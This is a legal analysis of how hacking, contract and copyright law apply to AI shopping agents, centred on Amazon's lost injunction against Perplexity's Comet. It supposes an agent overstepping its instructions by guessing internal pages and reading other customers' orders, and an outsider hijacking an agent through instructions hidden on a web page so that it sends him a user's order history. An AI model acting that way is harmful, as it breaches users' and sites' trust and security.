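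However, the route of the requests can't be the whole test. Suppose a criminal secretly installs software on a shopper's laptop and uses it to order goods from her account. The requests leave from her device and carry her cookie, yet no court would hold that she had entered the shop's computers and the criminal had not. Comet's users are in a very different position because they chose the browser, gave it the task and can stop it. That makes the court's result defensible, but the result then depends on who controls the agent as well as on whose device sends the requests. Smith left room for this by declining to decide whether Perplexity could, on other facts, control the Assistant "in such a way as to gain entry to Amazon's servers."

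### The precedents on either side

*Power Ventures* was Amazon's strongest precedent. The court held a company liable for what Amazon called a "relatively ministerial, user-directed task". A user had authorized that task by clicking "Yes, I do!", but the court still treated the company as a visitor to Facebook. It is hard to see why a shopper's typed request for a water filter should make the shopper the only visitor to Amazon.

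Smith wrote that the cases differ "in several respects", but he numbered only one. In *Power Ventures* the court had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook, and had analyzed authorization instead. He conceded that the earlier opinion's wording implied that Power had entered Facebook's servers. The court's assumption is a reason not to treat *Power Ventures* as a ruling on access, but it doesn't explain why Power's conduct was access and Perplexity's was not. The obvious explanation is that Power's own computers connected to Facebook, which is why Facebook could block its IP address. Smith didn't say this explicitly, but Ropes & Gray also read the lack of direct contact as the fact that decided the appeal.

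Perplexity's best case was *Meta Platforms v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 decision by a federal trial court in Northern California. BrandTotal's browser extension, UpVoice, logged data that Facebook sent to people's browsers as they used the site normally, and passed it on to BrandTotal. The court held that UpVoice reached only data that Meta had already sent to its users and was not "proactively" communicating with Meta's servers. Because the CFAA is a criminal statute, the court also declined to extend it to such conduct.

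The Assistant does more than UpVoice did. An extension that only logs data leaves no trace on Facebook's servers, while every click by the Assistant can send Amazon a new request. Smith accepted this difference and said that *BrandTotal* was not a perfect match either. Comet thus falls between the two cases. Its agent is as active as Power's software, but its connection to the site is like that of UpVoice's users, and the panel gave more weight to the connection.

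### Lenity and the California claim

Smith found further support in the rule of lenity. Even if Amazon's reading was reasonable, he wrote, liability here would require a "novel interpretation far afield" from the statute's purpose, which is to prevent hacking. He also worried that if Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers unlawfully, customers who used the Assistant could be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding and abetting. He thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose them to that.

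The concern for shoppers is reasonable, but the ruling protects them less than it seems to. Amazon's theory would have made the shopper an accomplice, whereas the court treats her as the one who accesses the site, so she would be the main offender if she lost her permission to enter. Liability is unlikely for now because she has a valid account and the law on exceeding authorized access is narrow. It would become more likely if Amazon told her personally to stay out.

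The CDAFA claim failed along with the federal one, although California's statute is broader. Its definition of access includes causing input to a computer's logical, arithmetical or memory functions, and the statute covers anyone who knowingly and without permission "causes to be accessed" a computer or network. Smith accepted that Amazon might be right about the broader definition, but held that the statute still applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was again the user.

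The opinion's reasoning is thinnest on this point, which Smith covers in a single paragraph. If a company's server chooses the next click on an Amazon page, the company seems, in ordinary English, to have some part in causing Amazon's computers to process that click. The user causes it too, but the quoted words don't limit the cause to one person. A court with a fuller record could distinguish the two statutes on this ground, and Amazon has good reason to ask for that.

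### The court's view of harm

To show irreparable harm, Amazon argued that it would lose customers' goodwill because the Assistant "may not select the best price, delivery method, or product recommendations". Smith called the evidence weak. He compared it with an earlier case in which US customs had detained goods that a company had promised to new customers with large orders. Those customers would not get their products, so the damage to goodwill was obvious. The harm from a slightly worse shopping experience is more abstract. It is also unclear whom a disappointed shopper would blame, since she chose to use the Assistant.

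Amazon's evidence on security was also insufficient. Perplexity said that Amazon's expert had been unable to fully reproduce the risks other researchers had reported, and that Perplexity had since dealt with them. Only one of the risks in the expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon. Smith accepted that the declaration gave some support to the idea that the Assistant could endanger Amazon's site, but not enough to favor an injunction.

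The remaining factors mostly followed from the ruling on access. Having found Amazon unlikely to prove a violation, the court saw no justification for an injunction that would keep Perplexity from fully operating a product it had spent large sums to develop. The public interest also weighed against the ban, which would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology." These findings therefore offer little guidance for a case in which a site does prove unlawful access or presents records of hijacked accounts.

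### What the ruling leaves open

Smith carefully limited the opinion to access under the two hacking statutes, for this agent on this site and on the record so far. He wrote that it does not establish "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and he expected the law to change as the technology does. The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, or how far the CFAA's loss provision extends. It also did not consider a separate claim under the CFAA's fraud provision, which Chesney's order had not addressed and Amazon did not argue on appeal.

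A footnote near the end preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users." It mentions users but not developers. Contract law determines what effect such terms have against either group.

The court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the computer crime statutes against one agent that runs on a shopper's own machine, on evidence from the first months of the lawsuit. Some summaries make the ruling sound broader. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, writes that Amazon cannot rely on those statutes to keep out agents of this kind. That may prove right in practice, because most local agents would send their requests along the same route as this one.

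On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, it called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Smith's opinion therefore remains precedent for federal trial courts in California and the circuit's other western states, and the lawsuit went back to the trial court.

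Amazon changed course eleven days later, on September 21, when it filed an amended complaint. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Constantin (2026) writes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the new complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law. The complaint gives only Amazon's account, and no court appears to have ruled on it yet.

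The accusation could matter a great deal, depending on what Amazon can prove. Evidence that Perplexity's servers had connected directly to Amazon's would be the most damaging, because the appeals court relied on a description of the system in which they never connect directly. Records showing that Perplexity directs the Assistant more closely than it had admitted would also matter, since Smith left open the question of control. A smaller inaccuracy might embarrass Perplexity without changing the result.

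### Where help turns into entry

WSGR Data Advisor suggests that developers ask who ultimately controls what their tool does and how much their own servers communicate with the site's. As the appeals court saw the facts, both answers favored Perplexity in Comet's case. For other agents, one or both answers will differ.

Eric Goldman, a law professor, compared the ruling with two older cases in comments he added to McCarthy's analysis. In *Cablevision*, a copyright case, a company offered a video recorder as a remote service. The court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button, even though the company ran the equipment. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, from 2007, Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman calls the facts murky, but as he understands them, RMG gave ticket brokers software that they used to buy scarce concert tickets quickly. RMG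 also kept helping the brokers, for instance by relaying their purchase requests through many IP addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them.

Goldman asks whether the reasoning in Perplexity's case would have left Ticketmaster with claims against the brokers alone, or whether *RMG* suggests that Amazon should win on other theories. The relays partly reconcile the cases if they passed requests to Ticketmaster from RMG's own addresses, because RMG was then in direct contact with the site, as Power was and Perplexity apparently was not. But it would be odd if a company could escape liability just by having its customers' computers make the last connection. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what developers do to help their users. He writes that the developer becomes the one who acts at some "undefined and currently invisible line". Until courts draw that line, he sees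 a risk of inconsistent rulings and expensive lawsuits.

### A cloud agent with the customer's log-in

If a shopper signs in to a store through a remote browser on the developer's servers and asks the agent there to buy a filter, the developer's machines contact the store directly. The main fact in Perplexity's favor is then missing, so Cooley sees a greater risk for agents that do not use the customer's computer as a relay. WSGR Data Advisor advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and other companies' websites.

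The developer can still argue that the customer is the one who enters the site. *Cablevision* shows that a customer can be the one who acts even when a company owns the equipment. Renting remote computers is also common. If an accountant opens a shop's website on a rented server, the accountant has visited the site, and the firm that owns the server has only supplied a machine. Smith's worry about turning ordinary shoppers into accomplices applies to cloud agents as well, since few shoppers know or care where their agent runs.

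But the firm that rents out a server does not choose what the accountant clicks, whereas the developer of a cloud agent supplies the machine and also runs the model that picks each action. Those facts are very close to *Power Ventures*, and a trial court in the Ninth Circuit would probably find that the developer had accessed the site. The outcome would then depend on whether the access was authorized, and a developer that had received a clear refusal would be in a weak position.

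Meta's agent Muse, which probably runs in the cloud, shows how such a case could begin. Amazon asked Meta to take Amazon out of Muse, and when Meta declined, Amazon began blocking the agent on September 20. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Constantin reports Meta's reply that Muse cannot see passwords because they stay in secure storage. Hiding the password protects the customer from the model, but it has less bearing on access because it doesn't change which computer connects to Amazon. In its message to Muse's users, Amazon cited its Conditions of Use and not the CFAA.

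### An agent on a schedule

A user might tell a local agent to check the price of coffee every Monday at six and order two bags if it is below $15. Even if she is asleep when the agent opens the store's page, she is most likely still the one who accesses the site. Smith described the Assistant as relying on direction from the user, but his reasoning does not seem to require the user to be at the keyboard at the time. She chose the store, the time and the condition, so the visit is as intentional as a payment by standing order.

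If she gives the agent a vaguer instruction, such as to keep the kitchen stocked, the model decides which stores to visit, when to go and what to buy. ZwillGen expects courts to look at how much autonomy an agent has and how much control its developer exercises. These are separate questions, because an agent that acts more independently of its user isn't necessarily under closer control by its developer, who may know nothing about this kitchen or this store. A site would have a better argument if the developer had made the relevant choices in advance, for example by programming the agent to check certain stores every night for all its users. Those visits would look like the developer's own, even if they came from the users' laptops.

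Scheduled tasks also tend to push agents into the cloud, because an agent running on a laptop can't work while the laptop is closed. Many developers will want their agents to work around the clock, and will then have to give up the arrangement that protected Perplexity.

### An agent that exceeds its instructions

Perplexity's argument that the Assistant has no intent apart from the user's works well only as long as the agent does what the user wants. The CFAA requires *intentional* access. If a user asks for a price comparison and the agent enters a part of the site that is closed to her, she did not intend that access, and the agent's developer may not have either. The agent is a tool, so its own intent does not count, and possibly nobody has committed the offense.

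In the most common situation, there is no unlawful access. An agent that orders the wrong filter, or three filters instead of one, has stayed within an account that its user is allowed to use. The user may want her money back, but under *Van Buren* the shop has no claim that she entered an area that was off limits to her.

Suppose instead that the agent meets an error page, guesses the address of an internal page and reads other customers' orders. This time there was a gate, and the site would pursue the developer, but it would have to prove more than a mistake. If the developer had trained or instructed its agent to try such workarounds, a court could find that it had intended them. If the developer only knew that agents sometimes behave this way, the CFAA fits poorly, because knowing about a risk is not the same as intending the result. A tort claim for carelessness would suit these facts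 better, and Smith expressly left tort claims open.

The clearest offender is an outsider who takes control of the agent. He might hide instructions on a web page that make a visiting agent open its user's account at another site and send him the user's order history. He is a person and acts intentionally, and he uses the agent much as the criminal in the earlier example uses software on the shopper's laptop. The developer's server chooses the clicks and the user's browser sends the requests, but neither the developer nor the user wanted the intrusion. Courts would have little trouble treating the outsider as the one who accessed the site, even though none of his own computers contacted it.

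### Open-source software on the user's own computer

Finally, a user may download a free agent, run it with a model on her own laptop and shop with it. The developer's case is even stronger here than with Comet, because no developer's server takes part and the programmers who published the code cannot see, steer or stop the visit. Only the user accesses the site. If the programmers did too, every browser maker would also be accessing every site its users visit.

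Many people who use open-source agents will still pay a company for access to a more capable model. Their software sends screenshots to the company's servers and gets instructions back, the exchange that the Ninth Circuit held was not enough by itself. The model company also has less control than Perplexity, because someone else wrote the software that does the clicking. It may not know which site the screenshots come from until they arrive. A project that ran relays to help its users avoid blocks would lose much of this protection and begin to resemble RMG.

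This arrangement is the hardest for a site to fight in court, because there is no company to send a letter to and the user can edit the software to send any user-agent string. The site can act against the user herself, and the Ninth Circuit's reasoning makes her the obvious defendant. Goldman sees no easy answer. He worries that if sites can turn their terms into barriers, people will risk serious liability for everyday browsing unless they first check whether each site permits it. But site owners need some power to exclude visitors in order to stop attacks, and he asks why the law shouldn't support Amazon's wishes when it had made them clear. The user would be in most danger under the CFAA if the site wrote to her personally and closed her account, and she then had her agent sign in under another name. Her position would be much the same as Power's after Facebook's letter.

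## Agreement: whom the terms of service bind

A website owner who cannot prove hacking can still sue for breach of contract. A customer who has agreed not to use an agent breaks that agreement whichever computer contacts the site, so this claim avoids the question that lost Amazon its injunction. The Ninth Circuit left Amazon free to regulate its users through its terms of service, and The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026) suggests that such restrictions may therefore become more important to companies. Amazon has since relied more on contract law in its amended complaint against Perplexity. But a contract binds only those who agree to it, and many sites ask for agreement in small print that visitors can credibly say they never saw.

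### How a visitor comes to agree

To decide whether a website's terms bind a visitor, American courts look at how the site seeks her agreement. With a "clickwrap", she must tick a box or press "I agree" before continuing, and courts routinely enforce the terms even if she never opened them. A "sign-in wrap" is a notice near a button that pressing it means accepting the terms. With a "browsewrap", the terms treat merely using the site as agreement. xAI's *Terms of Service*, which cover the chatbot Grok, do this for anyone "accessing and using" the service. Courts generally refuse to enforce a browsewrap against a visitor who had no reason to know about it.

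A visitor who knows about a site's terms has a weaker argument that they don't apply. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the federal appeals court in New York held a company to terms it had never clicked to accept. Register.com sold internet domain names and let the public look up who had registered each one. Verio's software queried this database daily to find potential customers. Each answer came with a notice that anyone submitting a query agreed not to use the data for mass marketing. Verio objected that the notice arrived only after the data. The court compared it to a visitor at a roadside stand who bites into an apple and then sees a sign asking for 50 cents. He may owe nothing for the first apple, but he can't return every day for another and claim he hasn't seen the sign.

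A cease-and-desist letter can give a developer notice of a website's terms. In *Southwest Airlines v. Kiwi.com* (2021), a federal court in Texas granted an injunction against a travel company that bought Southwest tickets for its own customers. Kiwi.com had kept using Southwest's website after the airline informed it of the terms by letter. Buying tickets for customers is close to what a shopping agent does, although Kiwi.com made the bookings itself.

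Ordinary customers rarely get letters, so a site has to rely on its screens to bind them to its terms. That can easily fail. Austin Skaggs, a Grok user, sued xAI over privacy, and xAI wanted to move the case to Texas, as its terms required. In August 2026, Beth Labson Freeman, a federal judge in San Jose, refused because Skaggs had never agreed to the terms.

The sign-up page had four buttons on a black background, for signing up through X, email, Apple or Google. According to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026), below the buttons were a line for people who already had an account, some empty space and, at the very bottom, a gray notice about the terms with white links. Freeman reasoned that a new user would see the line about existing accounts, realize that it didn't apply to him and read no further. The white links also did not stand out from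 the light gray text. On the chat screen, the box for questions was in the top third of the page and the notice was again at the bottom, this time without underlined links.

Freeman agreed with xAI that Skaggs should have expected some terms, since he had opened an optional account and used it repeatedly, but that was not enough. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, a user who hasn't seen the terms accepts them only if the site gave "reasonably conspicuous notice" and the user then did something that unambiguously showed agreement.

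A careful site can avoid this outcome. xAI and its affiliate X had won earlier cases in which the links were blue and sat between the buttons, or the plaintiffs admitted seeing the terms. Goldman, in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, calls the necessary changes trivially easy, and a mandatory checkbox would have avoided the dispute. But some sites don't want to add a step that might reduce sign-ups, and a ban on agents is harder to enforce when the screen presents it poorly.

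### What the terms say about agents

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) allow agents that meet certain conditions. They define an agent as software or a service that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone. An agent must identify itself "at all times" by putting the word "Agent" and its name in the user-agent string of every request. It may not imitate human typing or solve CAPTCHAs, must answer truthfully if asked whether it is a computer, and must stay away if Amazon has told it to. ConductAtlas' *Amazon Conditions of Use* (2026), a record of changes to the terms, shows that the identification rule was still in place in mid-September.

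The definition is very broad and, read literally, could cover a browser extension that tries discount codes at checkout or a script that reorders coffee every month.

eBay goes further. Since February 2026 its user agreement has banned "buy-for-me agents", along with any automated ordering that no human reviews, unless eBay gives permission. Reddit draws the line elsewhere. At a hearing in Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Anthropic's lawyer agreed with the judge that Reddit's terms let bots onto the site but forbid scraping, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. That difference matters later, because a ban on copying is easier to attack under copyright law than a ban on entering.

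Most of Amazon's customers probably opened their accounts before its terms mentioned agents. Amazon reserves the right to change the terms at any time, but courts do not always hold people to changes they weren't told about. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit refused to apply revised terms to an Amazon delivery driver because Amazon had not shown that its email gave him adequate notice. In August 2026 the Fourth Circuit considered a rent-payment website that could change its terms without notice and bind tenants the next time they opened the page. Goldman reports that the court held this made the company's promise to arbitrate illusory under Maryland law, even though tenants had ticked a box.

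That case concerned arbitration, so it doesn't directly decide whether a ban on agents is valid. Still, a customer could argue that nobody told her about the ban. Amazon emailed customers about new terms that took effect on August 14, 2026, but the changes it pointed out concerned disputes and the governing law. PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026) notes that Amazon did not point out the section on agents, and that it treats continued use of its services as acceptance.

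### Why sites rarely sue the user

The user is the easiest potential defendant to bind to a website's terms. She has an account in her own name, and the site usually shows her a notice about the terms when she signs in or places an order. Amazon's terms also make her responsible for "all activities" under her account, so she can't easily blame the agent for what it did.

A customer who shops on Amazon with an agent that sends the same user-agent string as Chrome breaks Amazon's identification rule, if she agreed to it. She may not know this is happening. The developer chooses the string, and an ordinary user has no practical way to change it.

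Amazon would still have little reason to sue her. A purchase may be worth $30, and the bad publicity from suing a customer would cost Amazon far more. Its new terms also make suing harder, because they send almost all customer disputes to individual arbitration. Each side must first give notice and negotiate for 60 days, and Amazon says it will pay most of the cost of arbitration. The arbitrator's decision sets no precedent, so a win against one shopper would not help Amazon against others.

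Amazon has a cheaper remedy, since its terms allow it to cancel orders and close accounts "in its sole discretion". Most sites will therefore use their contract with the user mainly to justify turning her away. A warning that she could lose her account may also persuade her to stop using the agent. But a site that closes many accounts loses customers it wanted to keep, possibly to competitors that allow agents.

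### When the agent clicks "I agree"

Suppose a user tells her agent to buy the filter from a shop she has never used. The agent opens an account, ticks the box accepting the terms and places the order, and she never sees the page. This raises the question of whether anyone has agreed to the terms.

American law settled much of this before AI agents existed. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. The act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a human reviewing it. The user's AI agent and the shop's ordering system both fit this definition. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract by interacting with each other, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. A person can also form a contract by interacting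 with an electronic agent, as when ordering from a website by hand.

In their comments, the drafters find the necessary intention in how people program and use the machine. They call an electronic agent a tool of the person who employs it, which is close to what the Ninth Circuit later said about Comet's Assistant. They also foresaw programs that learn from experience and act autonomously, and left it to courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

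Section 14 establishes that a contract can exist, but it does not identify the parties. Another section attributes an electronic act to a person if it was "the act of the person", which can be proved in any way. A federal statute on electronic signatures has a similar condition. If the user gave the agent the task and the account is in her name, the contract is almost certainly hers, even if the agent runs on the developer's servers. If the developer manages the account, the developer is the more natural party. Amazon alleges that Perplexity's earlier feature, Buy with Pro, placed orders through accounts that Perplexity managed.

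Some cases will be difficult, such as when a user asks only for a hotel's prices and the agent signs her up for a paid membership to see them. She never asked for the membership, but the hotel will argue that she chose the tool and should bear the risk. The 1999 act lets an individual undo an error she makes in dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. A court would have to stretch this provision to cover an error by her own agent, because it refers to an error by the individual.

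Notice is another problem. Section 14 leaves the terms of a contract to ordinary contract law, so a shop with a sign-in wrap must presumably still show conspicuous notice. Freeman judged Grok's page by what a person would notice, but an agent that reads the page's accessibility tree gets gray text as easily as white, however far it is from the button. The shop could argue that notice to the tool is notice to the user. Yet if the agent is only a tool, it has no knowledge for the law to impute to the user, as a human assistant would. A court could reasonably decide either way, and a shop that wants certainty should ask the user to confirm.

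An agent may also accept an online shop's terms that forbid agents, in which case the user breaches the contract as soon as she enters it. The shop could probably close her account, but it would have trouble persuading a judge that she knowingly breached the contract.

### When the developer itself has agreed

Developers make better defendants than users because they have more money, and one injunction can stop an agent for everyone who uses it. To enforce its terms against a developer, the site has to show that the developer itself agreed to them.

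hiQ, the company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles, had made one. It had accepted LinkedIn's User Agreement through its own business on the site. After the appeals court had twice protected hiQ under the CFAA, the case returned to Judge Edward Chen in San Francisco. In November 2022 he found that hiQ had breached the agreement through its scraping and its use of fake profiles, as Ropes & Gray recount. The fake profiles belonged to contractors who checked hiQ's data while logged in. The case ended a month later with an agreed judgment that included the $500,000 and a permanent injunction.

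LinkedIn's victory was less complete than these terms suggest. The parties negotiated the $500,000 figure. Chen had left open whether LinkedIn gave up its right to complain by tolerating hiQ for years, and the case settled before a jury could decide. A site that knows about an agent but doesn't object for a long time could face the same defense.

Chen reached a different result in *Meta v. Bright Data* in January 2024. Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and scraping tools, had accepted Meta's terms, which forbid automated collection, by having Facebook and Instagram accounts. But Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Chen read the terms as governing account holders' "use" of Facebook and Instagram. He held that they did not cover scraping public pages while logged out, when Bright Data was like any visitor without an account. He also rejected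 Meta's argument that the ban continued after Bright Data closed its accounts, which would have indefinitely barred the company from scraping public pages. Meta dropped the case the following month.

In *Reddit v. Anthropic*, by contrast, the federal judge Trina Thompson wrote in an order entered on March 30, 2026 that Anthropic and Reddit "are contractually bound by Reddit's User Agreement". Reddit had sued in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had scraped its users' posts to train Claude. If bot visits alone could create such a contract, almost any developer could be liable to almost any site.

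Thompson's sentence carries less weight than it seems to. She was deciding which court should hear the case, and as Rijo explains, her statements rest on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits. Chen ruled after both sides had presented evidence. The contracts also differ. Meta lost partly because of how it worded its terms, and other sites can draft theirs to cover logged-out visitors. They would still have to show that the visitor, like Verio, knew of the terms.

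An agent that places orders is usually logged in to the customer's account. Even if the developer also has an account, the developer isn't using that account when the agent places an order. By the logic of *Meta v. Bright Data*, the developer's contract would not cover what its customers do with their own accounts.

Amazon's wording seems designed to close this gap. Its rules on agents apply to anyone who would "use, allow, enable, or cause" an agent to interact with its services. A developer with an Amazon account has arguably promised not to enable an agent that breaks the rules, no matter who uses it. Courts may be reluctant to read the terms that broadly, since it would be odd for an employee's order of office supplies to limit which browsers a company may build.

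A developer's own testing is a stronger basis for binding it to the terms. A developer that wants its agent to shop reliably on Amazon will probably test it there, which requires accounts, and opening an account involves accepting the terms. Ticketmaster made a similar argument against RMG, which made ticket-buying software. In 2007 the court held that RMG had probably breached the website's terms because RMG had itself used the site. Amazon could seek Perplexity's records of such tests.

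The new arbitration clause might force Amazon to choose between relying on its terms and getting a public ruling. The lawsuit against Perplexity is exempt because it was pending before August 14, 2026. But if Amazon sued another developer and argued that the developer had accepted the current terms, the developer could reply that those terms require arbitration. The clause has exceptions, including one for injunctions against misuse of intellectual property, but it is unclear whether a ban on agents would fit any of them.

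### Inducing customers to break their contracts

Against a developer that never accepted its terms, a site can sue for interference with contract, which includes inducing customers to break their contracts. In California, the site must prove:

- a valid contract between the site and its customer;
- the developer's knowledge of that contract;
- intentional acts by the developer designed to bring about a breach or disruption;
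- an actual breach or disruption;
- resulting damage.

The developer can't induce a breach of terms that the customer never accepted, so it again matters whether the site's screens obtained the customer's agreement. The developer's knowledge of the terms is easier to prove. In its complaint, Amazon alleges that it had told Perplexity's executives about its rules on agents, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*.

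Intent is harder to judge. Perplexity could argue that it offers a browser for the whole web and that customers decide to shop on Amazon. But California courts also find intent where the defendant knew that a breach was substantially certain to follow. After Amazon's letter, Perplexity knew that Amazon required agents to identify themselves and that Comet's agent did not. Its customers could not comply even if they wanted to. The developer therefore has a larger part in the breach than a magazine that tells readers how to get around a shop's rules.

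A developer has a better defense, which is that either Amazon or its customer can end their contract at will. In 2020 the California Supreme Court held that a claim for interfering with such a contract requires an independently wrongful act, meaning one that is unlawful apart from the interference. Washington State, whose law governs Amazon's terms, requires an improper purpose or improper means for interference claims in general. If an agent's visits are not hacking, the site must show some other wrong, perhaps that the agent disguised itself. It would then be harder to win a claim against a developer that openly identifies its agent but ignores a request to stay away than against one that hides its agent.

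*Reddit v. Anthropic* is of limited help on this tort. Thompson wrote that Reddit had shown interference with its user contracts, again on the basis of allegations, but the promises at issue were mainly Reddit's own promises to protect its users' privacy. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026) explains that the users' privacy rights distinguished the claim from a copyright claim. A shop that objects to agents would instead complain that its customers broke their promises to the shop.

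### When copyright law overrides the contract

Even if a contract is valid, a site may be unable to enforce it to control copying, because federal copyright law pre-empts, or displaces, some state claims. Under section 301 of the Copyright Act, a state claim is pre-empted if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the claim protects a right equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy or distribute a work. The claim survives if it requires an "extra element" that makes it qualitatively different from a copyright claim.

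Appeals courts disagree about when a contract supplies that element. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a software license that limited the use of a telephone directory on CD-ROM. It reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only its parties. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit rejected the claim of a lyrics website whose terms forbade commercial copying. The court held that a promise not to copy protects essentially the same right as copyright does.

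*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) went further, on different grounds. X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data for scraping and selling public posts. Judge William Alsup, in San Francisco, dismissed all its claims, including breach of contract and interference with contract. He found that X had not supported its claims about access to its systems with enough facts. He also found that its claims about copying and selling posts conflicted with the aims of federal copyright law, and he did not rely on the two-part test to decide this.

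X's users own the copyright in their posts, and X has only a nonexclusive license. Alsup objected that X wanted to exclude others from work it didn't own, and to charge for copying that federal law might permit as fair use. He called the result a "private copyright system". In November 2024 he let X revive claims about strain on its servers, which have little to do with who owns the posts.

Less than two years later, Thompson reached almost the opposite conclusion in the same federal district. Anthropic had moved Reddit's case to federal court in July 2025, arguing that all five of Reddit's claims (breach of contract, interference, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels and unfair competition) were really about copyright. Thompson accepted that Reddit's posts were the kind of work copyright covers, but she found an extra element beyond copyright in every claim and sent the case back to state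 court. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* reports that, on the contract claim, she pointed to Reddit's limits on "methods of access" and its rules protecting its technical infrastructure.

The complaints' different emphases make the two orders easier to reconcile. The claims that Alsup found in conflict with copyright law were about copying and selling posts, while Reddit complained about how Anthropic accessed its site and what Anthropic said about its own conduct. But Reddit's case is also about copying posts to train a model, and its lawyers had good reason to describe it in other terms. Procedure also helped Reddit, because Anthropic had to prove that the case belonged in federal court, and any doubt counted against it.

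An appeals court may never review Thompson's reasoning, because a federal statute generally bars review of orders that return a case to state court for lack of jurisdiction. The reasoning still doesn't bind other courts, and the state court can probably consider pre-emption again as a defense. No appeals court appears to have reviewed Alsup's order either.

Other rulings have favored defendants on related claims. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York held that copyright law pre-empted unjust enrichment claims over the training of AI models (Sookman, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, 2025). In July 2026 another New York judge rejected Reddit's unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims against Perplexity and SerpApi, a company that sells a scraping tool. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge considered both claims to be essentially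 about unauthorized copying and did not accept the bypassing of technical barriers as an extra element. Thompson had relied on such bypassing to save Reddit's unjust enrichment claim. Neither New York ruling pre-empted a contract claim, but in light of *ML Genius*, a site would do better to bring one in California.

### A ban on agents and a ban on copying

Much of what an agent does on a shopping site, such as logging in, filling a cart and placing an order, falls outside an author's exclusive rights. A contractual duty to identify oneself or leave CAPTCHAs alone is not equivalent to any of those rights either. A contract claim based on orders placed by an unidentified agent should therefore survive the two-part preemption test, even in a court that follows *ML Genius*. Alsup's concern about private copyright also has little force here, since copyright policy gives nobody a right to buy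 goods through software.

A developer could object that a computer can't show a page without copying it, so a ban on visits by agents is also a ban on copying by agents. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Primed to Remand Reddit's Anthropic AI Scraping Suit* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made a related argument, equating scraping with copying, and that the judge pressed him on it. The argument fits Reddit's terms better than Amazon's rules on agents. If a site admits bots and forbids only scraping, the ban looks a lot like a ban on copying. But Amazon's rules apply even to an agent that copies only what it needs to display a page.

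A site's contract claim is weaker against agents that only read. Amazon's terms also forbid "any collection and use of any product listings, descriptions, or prices". A claim that an agent took a list of prices and showed it to its user would be mostly about copying information. Copyright doesn't protect facts such as prices, but many courts still treat facts within a larger work as covered by copyright when deciding whether copyright law pre-empts a contract claim. The site could then lose its contract claim and have no copyright claim to replace it.

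Customer reviews would be Amazon's riskiest basis for a claim. Its terms give it only a nonexclusive license to them, so it is in much the same position as X was with its users' posts. If Amazon sued over an agent that read two hundred reviews of a filter and told its user that the seal leaks, it would be trying to control the use of other people's words. A court that agreed with Judge Alsup would probably not allow that.

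The remedy a site seeks can also weaken its case. A claim for the cost of detecting unidentified agents concerns access, but a claim for the license fee a developer would have paid for the site's content starts to resemble one for copyright infringement, even if the contract never mentions copying.

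## Harm: what a site must prove and what it can win

A site that can show a broken contract or unauthorized access still has to show harm. The CFAA requires at least $5,000 in losses within one year. Trespass to chattels has no minimum loss, but the visits must affect the site's computers. Contract law requires neither a minimum loss nor an effect on the computers, though a site that can't prove its losses may win very little money.

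### What counts as loss

Under the CFAA, loss means "any reasonable cost" that a victim bears, such as what it spends on responding to a break-in, assessing the damage and restoring data or systems. Lost revenue counts only if an interruption of service caused it. The statute separately defines "damage" as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, and some claims require both damage and loss.

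In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court read "any reasonable cost" more narrowly than its wording, which alone could cover almost anything. The case concerned a police officer who looked up a license plate for money. Justice Barrett wrote that both definitions focus on "technological harms", such as corrupted files, that hacking usually causes. They fit badly when someone misuses information they were allowed to see, because that leaves the computer unchanged. She took this as one more sign that Congress had not meant the statute to cover the officer's conduct.

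Courts disagree about whether her remarks also limit what a company can claim after a real break-in. The Ninth Circuit read them that way in *hiQ*. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Utah and several neighboring states, rejected that reading in January 2026 in *Moxie Pest Control (Utah), LLC v. Nielsen*. A sales president at a rival pest-control company had paid a man to join Moxie and hand over his password. The rival then copied Moxie's sales figures without harming the system. The court held that Moxie could count the cost of finding out who had got in and how. The cost of investigating how the rival used the figures would not count, because that is a business harm.

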